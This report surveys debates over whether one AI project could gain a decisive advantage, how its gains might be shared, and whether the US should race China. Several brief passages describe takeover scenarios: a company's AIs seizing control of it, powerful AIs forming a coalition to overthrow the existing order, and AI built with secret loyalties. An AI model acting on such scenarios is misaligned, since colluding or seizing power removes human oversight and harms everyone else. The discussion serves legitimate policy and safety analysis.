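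Christiano objected in the discussion that a project hoarding its discoveries would still need machines, energy and other people's private innovations, so projects that traded for these would be radically faster. Kokotajlo accepted that in a booming economy, a backer who earned nothing would soon be poor compared with those who earned money. He suggested that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the boom. Another commenter suggested selling a service while hiding the method, as Google does with search. Anthropic was doing something similar in 2026 with its unreleased internal models.

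### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and withdrew its main argument. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time.

If a project has 30 ideas its rivals lack, and the rivals discover ten a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to a hundred a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. But if Kokotajlo's history is right, the lead needed for domination is still 300 ideas, or 30 years of progress at the old rate.

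| Speed of progress | Lead from 30 hoarded ideas | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 100 times faster | 11 days | 3.6 months |

The leader falls short by a factor of ten in every row. When progress is ten times as fast, it must hoard ideas ten times as fast to keep its three-year lead. Kokotajlo compared this to stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

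Whether the leader can do that depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, they all accelerate along the same path, so a three-year lead would survive and the original argument would work. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that a leader might find 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and take 90 per cent from public work, which also speeds up its rivals. The leader's lead in ideas would then still grow slightly, but its lead in time would shrink dramatically.

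One reader suggested that this shrinkage might be offset. If technology sped up but human leaking and spying did not, a project could hoard many more ideas before rivals got them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if a project could keep it, and that such leads were common at the start. He also thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. To his surprise, Christiano had agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo answered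 that the company need not fight the American government, because it might take over the government from inside through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company.

### Several winners, and everyone else

Several projects can stay in contention while most of the world is shut out. Kokotajlo thought that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa and Asia if the others had not resisted. Their rivalry prevented a single empire, but they still divided most of Africa among themselves. Christiano said in 2021 that Google was already about 1 per cent of the American economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10 to 20 per cent. He also expected workers to receive a smaller share of income and wages to become more unequal.

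Competition can also lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the rise of agriculture as a precedent, since competitive pressure brought it about without anyone deciding on it. He thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent such a future, and finds it hard to see what else could. Having several evenly matched projects provides none of these. According to Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly take over but still predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth, and that the planet's rulers will probably not be much like us.

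A slow takeoff may make safety harder in one respect. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that the first safe AI in a fast takeoff would have only human opponents, whereas in a slow one it might have to compete with unsafe AIs already in use. The projects' AIs might also not stay on opposite sides. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo worried most that powerful AIs would form a coalition with one another and overthrow the existing order, in which case all the human rivals would lose, even if they were closely matched.

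## The view that a winner could share the gains

One AI project could outpace all the others without leaving anyone worse off. If AI increased the world's wealth enough, the winner could make everyone richer at little cost to itself. Suppose one company's AI doubled the world's yearly output of more than $100 trillion, and the company collected the whole increase. It could give away a tenth of that, enough to pay every person on Earth about $1,200 a year, and still keep about $90 trillion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the potential for much more than a doubling, with enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle "that today's billionaires would envy".

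People who hold this view accept that there may be one winner and ask what it would do with the gains, so they don't have to settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Projects that expected a share would have less to fear from losing, which might change how hard they race.

An essay on inequality after AI, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, grants that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, might let even the poor live like kings. It adds that something might still seem wrong if a few immortal trillionaires controlled most of the universe's resources forever, leaving hardly anyone else with a say.

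### Income, access and power

A winner could share its income, access to its technology, or its power. Someone who gets a yearly payment from the winner has income but no use of the AI. A hospital that can run the winner's best model has access for as long as the winner keeps the service on. A country that can veto what the winner does with its AI has power, even if it receives no money.

Of income, access and power, income is the safest for the winner to share, because it can earn the money again next year. Access to the winner's AI helps rivals catch up, for instance by distillation, so granting it widely could shorten the winner's lead. Power may be impossible to take back once shared. A cautious winner might therefore give away a great deal of money but keep access and power to itself.

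OpenAI's leaders have changed their minds about access. In a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025), chief executive Sam Altman recalled that many people around the company in its early days thought AI should stay in the hands of a trusted few. He now wanted to "build a brain for the world" and let people use it for almost anything. He also promised to let users make some decisions about how ChatGPT behaves, though that is much less than a say in what OpenAI builds.

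### Why generosity might cost so little

As Bostrom noted, people usually value a second fortune less than the first. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from 1 unit of wealth to 2 adds as much as going from 500,000 to a million.

Suppose a project has 1 unit and the prize is a million units. It can split the prize with an equally strong rival or race for an even chance of winning it all. The loser of the race keeps only 1 unit.

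| Choice | Value with logarithmic utility | Value with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| A certain half | 13.1 | 500,000 |
| An even chance of everything or 1 unit | 6.9 | 500,000.5 |

With logarithmic utility, a guaranteed half of the prize has nearly twice the utility of the coin toss. The project should race only if it is at least about 95 per cent sure of winning. It would prefer any guaranteed amount above 1,000 units, a thousandth of the prize, to the coin toss.

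With linear utility, each unit is worth as much as the last, so the two choices are almost equal. The project still has some reason to make a deal, because racing may waste some of the prize. If the race would destroy 1 per cent of it, the gamble is worth only 495,000. But a project that put its own chances at 51 per cent would race anyway, and rivals can easily both think they are slightly ahead.

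These calculations apply before anyone has won. Afterwards the winner has a million units for certain, and giving half away lowers its utility from 13.8 to 13.1, a loss of about 5 per cent. The loss is small, but a wholly selfish winner would still keep everything, so the argument needs a winner that cares at least slightly about other people. Suppose it gave 1 unit each to 10,000 people who had 1 unit each. It would lose 0.01 of utility, and each of them would gain 0.69. The winner would make this gift if it cared about a stranger even one five-hundred-thousandth as much as about itself. If everyone's utility were linear, it would have to care about strangers as much as about itself.

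When it comes to comfort, most people are probably closer to the logarithmic case. But sharing doesn't help a founder who wants to be the richest person alive, or a ruler who wants nobody to be able to overrule him. Some generous people have linear utility too. A philanthropist who thinks saving two lives is twice as good as saving one might give everything away and still refuse to let anyone else choose the recipients.

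States want security, which depends on how strong they are compared with others. Half the world's income would satisfy the citizens of almost any country, but a state with half the world's military power would still face an equally strong rival. A state might therefore share income generously but be very reluctant to share power.

An AI might have the kind of linear goal that Bostrom described. If that AI won and its goal left out human welfare, it would share only what it was forced to. The diminishing-returns argument is reassuring about human winners with ordinary appetites, but not about such an AI.

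### What the market would share

A winner that never gave anything away would still share some of its gains by selling things. If a client pays $5 for an AI to draft a contract that used to cost $500, the client saves $495. Competition between suppliers would keep the price low, but a lone winner could charge $499 while human lawyers still offered the same work for $500, and more than $500 once they had all retired or found other jobs.

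A monopolist usually doesn't know what each customer would pay, so it sets one price, and customers who would have paid more keep the difference. An AI company that knew its customers very well might be able to charge each of them nearly the most they would pay.

People could also gain by selling their work to the winner, even if its machines were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can produce one design or one meal. Each meal cooked means ten fewer designs if the machine cooks it, but only one fewer if the person does. If the winner buys the person's meals for five designs each, it saves five designs per meal, and the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one.

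This works only if the machine's time is scarce. If the winner can always run another machine for $10 an hour, a machine-cooked meal costs ten cents in machine time, and no cook can earn more than ten cents an hour. The cook still gains a little from the trade but can't live on it unless food and housing have become about as cheap as the cooking.

Share ownership would spread the gains further. Anyone with a pension invested in the winner would benefit, and projects could insure themselves against losing by owning parts of one another. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft holds 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion at the time, so it would profit if OpenAI won even if its own models fell behind. But a small part of the population owns most shares, and countries whose savers hold few foreign investments would get very little this way. Buying shares also doesn't necessarily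 bring power, as the voting terms of Anthropic's planned share sale show.

### Promising in advance

The gains might therefore be spread widely or hardly at all if left to the market, so some writers would prefer a commitment to share them. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the "common good principle", by which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, from the reading group on his book, summarises his case for agreeing on this early, which is that people have little reason to demand special terms while they don't know who will benefit most. But few people think the subject important at such an early stage.

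The principle doesn't specify amounts or penalties. Bostrom suggested that a company could put it into practice with a "windfall clause", under which profits above a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, would go to everyone. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea in detail.

Under their proposal, a company would sign a contract long before any windfall, promising to donate part of its profits if they ever became unprecedentedly large. They define a windfall as profits of at least about 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They use a share of world product because a sum that is huge today might be ordinary in an economy that AI had made many times larger. Their illustrative scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket. The last column shows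 what the rates add up to.

| Profits as a share of world product | Rate on profits in this bracket | Share of total profits owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 per cent rate. Anthropic would owe nothing at its 2026 size even if all its revenue were profit. A company whose profit equalled the whole world's output would still keep more than half of it.

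A company can afford to sign because the trigger is so unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After allowing for the low probability and discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, they put the cost of the promise at about $650 million today, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

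In return, they argue, the company would gain goodwill and recruit more easily. They cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to seize a company that had already promised to share, and other countries would object if its home government tried. The company would start to benefit at once and would bear the costs decades later, if at all.

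Directors have duties to their shareholders, so it isn't obvious that they could legally sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues looked mainly at Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated. Courts there give directors a lot of discretion, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million, and he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay if anyone in 2005 had known how much the options would be worth, but nobody did. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause is a new kind of contract and that a court might depart from precedent.

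By the same reasoning, companies would need to sign before they can see a windfall coming. If the imaginary company had an even chance of the same profits starting in five years, the promise would cost it about $1.4 trillion by the same method, which would be a very good reason not to sign.

The clause could also raise little money, because a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might spend nearly everything it earned on expansion and report little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that signatories might hold their profits down with needless spending. They suggest basing payments on market value instead, which is harder to understate without upsetting shareholders.

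Companies sometimes offer to share a windfall for selfish reasons, as Union Minière did after mining uranium for the atomic bomb in the Belgian Congo. Its profits were so large that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The people of the Congo, who were supposed to benefit, had no part in the decision.

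### The commitment problem

Even a project that sincerely promises to share the gains may not do so after it wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself not to demand more later. Its rival, expecting to be weaker later, may attack now, although both would prefer a lasting settlement. This can happen even if the rising state sincerely promises restraint.

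An agreement between two AI projects to split the prize would be hard to enforce. Once one of them had won, keeping its word would mean giving up half the prize, while breaking it would risk only what the others could still do in response. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from them, so it could refuse to share or stop sharing later.

Diminishing returns do make the promise easier to enforce. In the earlier example of a prize of a million, a winner who broke the deal might run some risk that the others would overthrow it and leave it with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, a risk of just over 5 per cent would be enough to make the winner keep the deal. With linear utility, the risk would have to be about 50 per cent. Weak enforcement might therefore be enough for a winner whose returns diminish quickly, but some enforcement would still be necessary.

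A binding promise is easier to obtain before anyone knows the outcome. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after the explosion are feasible only if people work on them before it starts. But signing a contract early does not make it easier for a court to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that any company owing large sums under their clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, able to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. Their scale does include small payments on profits below the windfall level, which would help to prove in court that the company meant to be bound and would give the recipients time to get organised.

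Outside ownership would give other people a claim on the winner from the start. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving shares to the bodies that would distribute the money. They recommend non-voting shares, to avoid legal problems, so these bodies would have a right to income but no control. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the rival plans for redistribution differ mainly in how much control citizens would get over the machines and companies that produce the income, and they rank the plans on that basis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs.) Charity gives citizens no control, and a basic income gives them a little, through their votes for the government that pays it. A state investment fund gives them more, because the state can act as a shareholder, and personally owned shares give them more still.

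At the far end of Trammell and Ho's scale, each citizen would own some equipment fitted with a switch that could turn it off or destroy it. People could then stop the machines as workers now stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and acknowledge that building ways to destroy vital infrastructure would be immensely risky. But the example does show the weakness of ordinary shares, because a shareholder, unlike someone with a switch, needs a court to enforce their claim.

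A government could enforce sharing by taxing the winner. O'Keefe and colleagues consider tax more legitimate than charity and say their clause shouldn't replace it. But they doubt that any government would tax a windfall and distribute it worldwide, since national taxes mostly benefit the country's own citizens. Competition law may not help either, because American courts don't treat merely having a monopoly as an offence. And if a government owned the winning project, it would have to enforce sharing on itself.

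Governments might also have less reason to look after their citizens. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that cheap AI labour would remove a major pressure on countries to serve their people, though established democracies might continue to do so for a while. Trammell and Ho describe a similar worry but question it, because rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and nothing forces them to stop. This is decent evidence that voters will support people who can't work, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the voters themselves no longer produced the wealth.

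AI might also help enforce a deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting to build AI tools for deal-making now, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. An AI could search a contract for loopholes or audit the winner's accounts. More ambitiously, the winner might rely on AI systems that its rivals had inspected and that would refuse orders to break the agreement. The rivals would have to confirm that the winner was actually using these systems and that nobody could retrain them. This might still be the best hope against a very powerful winner, because the others wouldn't have to be strong enough to punish it for breaking the agreement.

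### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019. It had started as a nonprofit and found that it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The company negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

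OpenAI's profit cap was designed for a world with one winner. In 2020 Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach, and that one group of investors certainly shouldn't have that. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes this remark and Altman's statement to Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits.

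Two years later, OpenAI had removed the cap. The open letter cited reports that investors had made recent funding conditional on removing it. SoftBank had promised $30 billion and could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. In his May 2025 letter to staff, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but didn't "in a world of many great AGI companies".

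OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. All shareholders now hold ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive a larger stake if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation also appoints the company's whole board. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks.

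The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if it has the runaway success that OpenAI designed the cap for. Suppose that investors and employees could have claimed up to $1 trillion in total under the old caps. If the company produces $1.2 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps and now gets $312 billion, not counting any extra shares it might receive. If the company produces $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion, again without the extra shares.

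Altman's explanation assumes that many projects will stay in contention, as Christiano's side expects. That may well be right. But the cap was insurance against one project pulling far ahead, and insurance can be worth keeping even when the outcome it covers is unlikely. The better defence of dropping the cap is that keeping it put $10 billion from SoftBank at risk.

OpenAI dropped the cap because it needed money from investors who could put it elsewhere. It hadn't won anything yet, so this wasn't quite the failure that Fearon's argument predicts. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that investors might prefer companies that hadn't signed their clause. OpenAI had also left room for change in its 2019 announcement, writing that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". A promise made early can be dropped at any point before it comes due, and humanity at large had no part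 in the negotiations.

OpenAI had originally planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but reversed this after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State enforcement therefore preserved the nonprofit's control, but not the profit cap. According to the open letter, OpenAI's earlier contract gave Microsoft no right to AGI. Fortune reported that the new deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032.

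### Proposals in 2026

By 2026, much of the discussion had shifted from company pledges to public ownership. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that the paper also proposed taxes on lasting AI profits and treated access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity. OpenAI acknowledged that the gains might concentrate in a few firms like itself, but left open who would pay for the fund. The paper also included a trigger rather like the Windfall Clause's. Workers would get extra help once AI's measured effects on wages and unemployment passed preset thresholds, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*.

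The American senator Bernie Sanders went much further and proposed that the public own half of the major AI companies through a fund worth $7 trillion. In Britain, Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, argued for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). These plans address part of the commitment problem, because the public would own its share before anyone had won and wouldn't have to rely on the winner's generosity.

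Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very unlike the industries that pay for existing state funds such as Norway's and Alaska's. That seems right in at least one way, since AI companies, unlike oilfields, can move abroad. But Trammell and Ho point out that a state fund can keep collecting dividends and voting its shares wherever a company moves, so shares are more useful when a company can move. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, questions the companies' motives, suggesting that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, they would be acting much as Union Minière did, and the public might still benefit.

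A national fund would share income with one country's citizens, whereas the Windfall Clause was meant to benefit everyone. Such a fund could also concentrate power while spreading income. Under Sanders's plan, the US government, whose citizens make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, would own half of each major AI company.

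## The view that the right side must race to win

A winner strong enough to ignore everyone else would share its gains only if it wanted to. Some people conclude that what matters most is who wins, and that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does. The fullest statement of this view is Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His case has four main premises:

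1. Someone will build superintelligence before long.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain decisive power over everyone else.
3. The difference between a democratic and an authoritarian winner matters more than the extra danger that racing creates.
4. If the democracies held back, China would not.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a long lead is safer than a close race, because a country that is far ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moments without being overtaken. He concludes that even someone who cares only about safety should want the United States to be far ahead.

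American politicians made a simpler case in September 2026, when they rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead.

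These politicians left out that Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for safety, so that the United States can use some of it to proceed cautiously. Trump warned that new "guardrails" could undermine the lead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

### Will someone build it anyway?

Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that if people can invent something, sooner or later someone will. Martin thinks this makes an indefinite pause impractical, but it doesn't rule out slowing down. If restraint delayed superintelligence by ten years, researchers and governments would have ten more years to prepare, even if somebody eventually built it. The first premise supports racing only if superintelligence will arrive soon whatever anyone does.

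Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, agreed, and accused Amodei of wanting rules that would protect the leading companies.

This advice is consistent with racing against China, because the other American companies could carry on if one stopped. But for the same reason, a company that stopped alone would do little for safety and would lose ground to its rivals. Martin says none of the leading companies wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

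### What the first builder would gain

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for decisive power is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If AI made military progress ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would be enough.

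Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show what such a lead would do against China. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons too. He argues that better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence.

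Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that being first would be enough. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They think a lead large enough to dominate would be hard to achieve while AI companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their models.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its builder defeat any rival, and conclude that this makes racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might judge a limited strike less dangerous than permanent defeat. The United States would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, because an AI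 could outclass every rival only if it had improved extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If that happened, the AI would be powerful enough to defeat the American military too.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
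- The United States might hide its progress, but an enormous data centre and its power supply are hard to hide.
- China might hold back because it thought it could win. But the race would then have to be very close, which would leave the Americans no time for caution.

Theft creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, China can keep up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

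The first of these replies treats awareness as all or nothing, but a government might understand AI well enough to invest heavily in it and not well enough to risk a war over it. The United States might get through that period safely, but it would be relying on a guess about how another government's thinking develops during a crisis.

Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. In response, he proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on building its own superintelligence. This deal has the commitment problem, because the United States would soon be able to break its promises. China might still accept if it had no better option, but it would do better to act earlier, while it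 had other options.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reply in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge one another. Moving faster would shorten that period but leave less time to learn how to control the AI. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already making developers cut corners.

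Someone who expects AI to bring only a large but ordinary advantage need not accept Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, but also has much less reason to race, because the losers could catch up later.

### How much it matters who wins

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to obey. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with obedient robots and AI surveillance would have almost nothing to fear from a coup or a rebellion, so the regime could last forever. He says he doesn't know which values are right, and prefers democracy because it can correct its mistakes.

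The worry about permanent rule applies to an American winner too. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in control of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and that a coup would be far easier. A race would increase this danger by requiring speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight.

Aschenbrenner answers this in his next essay, *IV. The Project*. He says the American military is already strong enough to seize power, but laws, courts and customs that have lasted for centuries prevent it. One custom he mentions is that generals refuse illegal orders. Robot soldiers would remove that protection unless their makers built them to refuse such orders too, which a rushed project might not do.

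It is still reasonable to think that permanent dictatorship is less likely if the United States wins. How much extra risk would that justify? Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it should go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance.

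The answer can change if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is then a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. On these numbers, the United States should build only if it considers extinction less than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Many people would consider extinction far worse than that. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who heard during the Second World War that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

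The example also treats China's 20 per cent as fixed. If American restraint cut it to 5 per cent, holding back would be the better choice even for someone who feared domination as much as extinction.

### Whether restraint would slow the rival

Aschenbrenner expects China to make an enormous effort once its leaders understand what is at stake. He compares it to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. By his estimate, Chinese chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and it could steal the methods it lacked.

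This shows that China could race, but there is less evidence that it has chosen to. Participants in discussions described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, under its "AI Plus" strategy. Rendall and colleagues wrote in autumn 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they could have missed a secret programme. Aschenbrenner's claim is also about what China will do later, so China's present behaviour can't refute it.

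An American race might also convince China to start racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a country races, it persuades its rival that racing is the only protection. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essays likewise make a dangerous contest more likely by presenting it as a forecast.

But even slowing down might not reassure China. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw both Amodei's appeal and the opposition to it as versions of the same plan to contain China. China's foreign ministry criticised both "vicious competition" and fear-driven calls to curb AI, so it wasn't offering to slow down either.

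Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and others can influence its choice. That is probably right, but much of the case for racing would survive if American restraint had only a small effect on China's decision.

### Spending a lead on caution

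Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one. After a six-month stop for safety checks, a country that had been two years ahead would still lead by 18 months, but one that had been two months ahead would be four months behind.

Racing early could therefore allow a project to slow down later. A year of safety work might also achieve more then than it would now, because researchers could study nearly superintelligent models and use them to do some of the work.

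This depends on China not speeding up as well. Suppose the two countries are level and each is three years from superintelligence. If only the United States doubles its speed, it will be nearly there in 18 months and can then spend up to 18 months on safety before China catches up. It still has up to three years to prepare, and it has much better models for the second half. If both double their speed, they arrive together in 18 months, so neither has a lead to use for safety work and both have lost 18 months of preparation.

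The leader would also have to be willing to stop. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months' lead might be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, which is a reason not to give up any of it. If the United States had a two-year lead and needed to stay three months ahead, it could stop for 21 months, but only if it knew exactly how far behind China was. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so a cautious government would keep a large margin.

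Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. Finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if competition forces its release anyway. They add that making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only one of five possible catastrophes, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause a collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Preventing these would take laws, treaties and new institutions, which AI progress can't speed up much.

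Aschenbrenner considers a treaty to slow down "fanciful". Cold War arms control left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' head start in AI could be decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking the agreement. A lead would be the only protection that didn't depend on a rival's honesty. But once it was ahead, the United States would still have to resist the same temptation to press on.

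### One project instead of several

Competition among American companies could also use up the lead, because no company would want to stop for six months if another would overtake it. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into one national effort. He thinks the government might work with the companies as it does with Boeing, and he doesn't expect the military to employ all the researchers.

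Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies government control, because no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes what might be needed, including servers with no outside connection and checks on where every component came from. Aschenbrenner also wants elected governments, rather than chief executives, to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He would include close allies, much as Britain and the United States secretly pooled their nuclear research during the Second World War.

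Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether a merger would achieve these aims:

| Issue | Why one project might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No Western competitor would be left to beat | Regulation could also slow several projects, and competitors have reasons to expose each other's safety failures |
| Racing with China | Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead | China might merge its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the American one |
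| Theft | Government security would protect fewer systems | A bigger prize would attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Power | The government could write checks and balances into the design | The project might ignore them once it was powerful enough |

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. Several competing companies must sell their best AI to keep their customers, which gives everyone else some access to it. They also employ experts who could notice if one of the companies was building AI with secret loyalties. A single project could promise to sell access and admit inspectors, but it could break those promises and survive.

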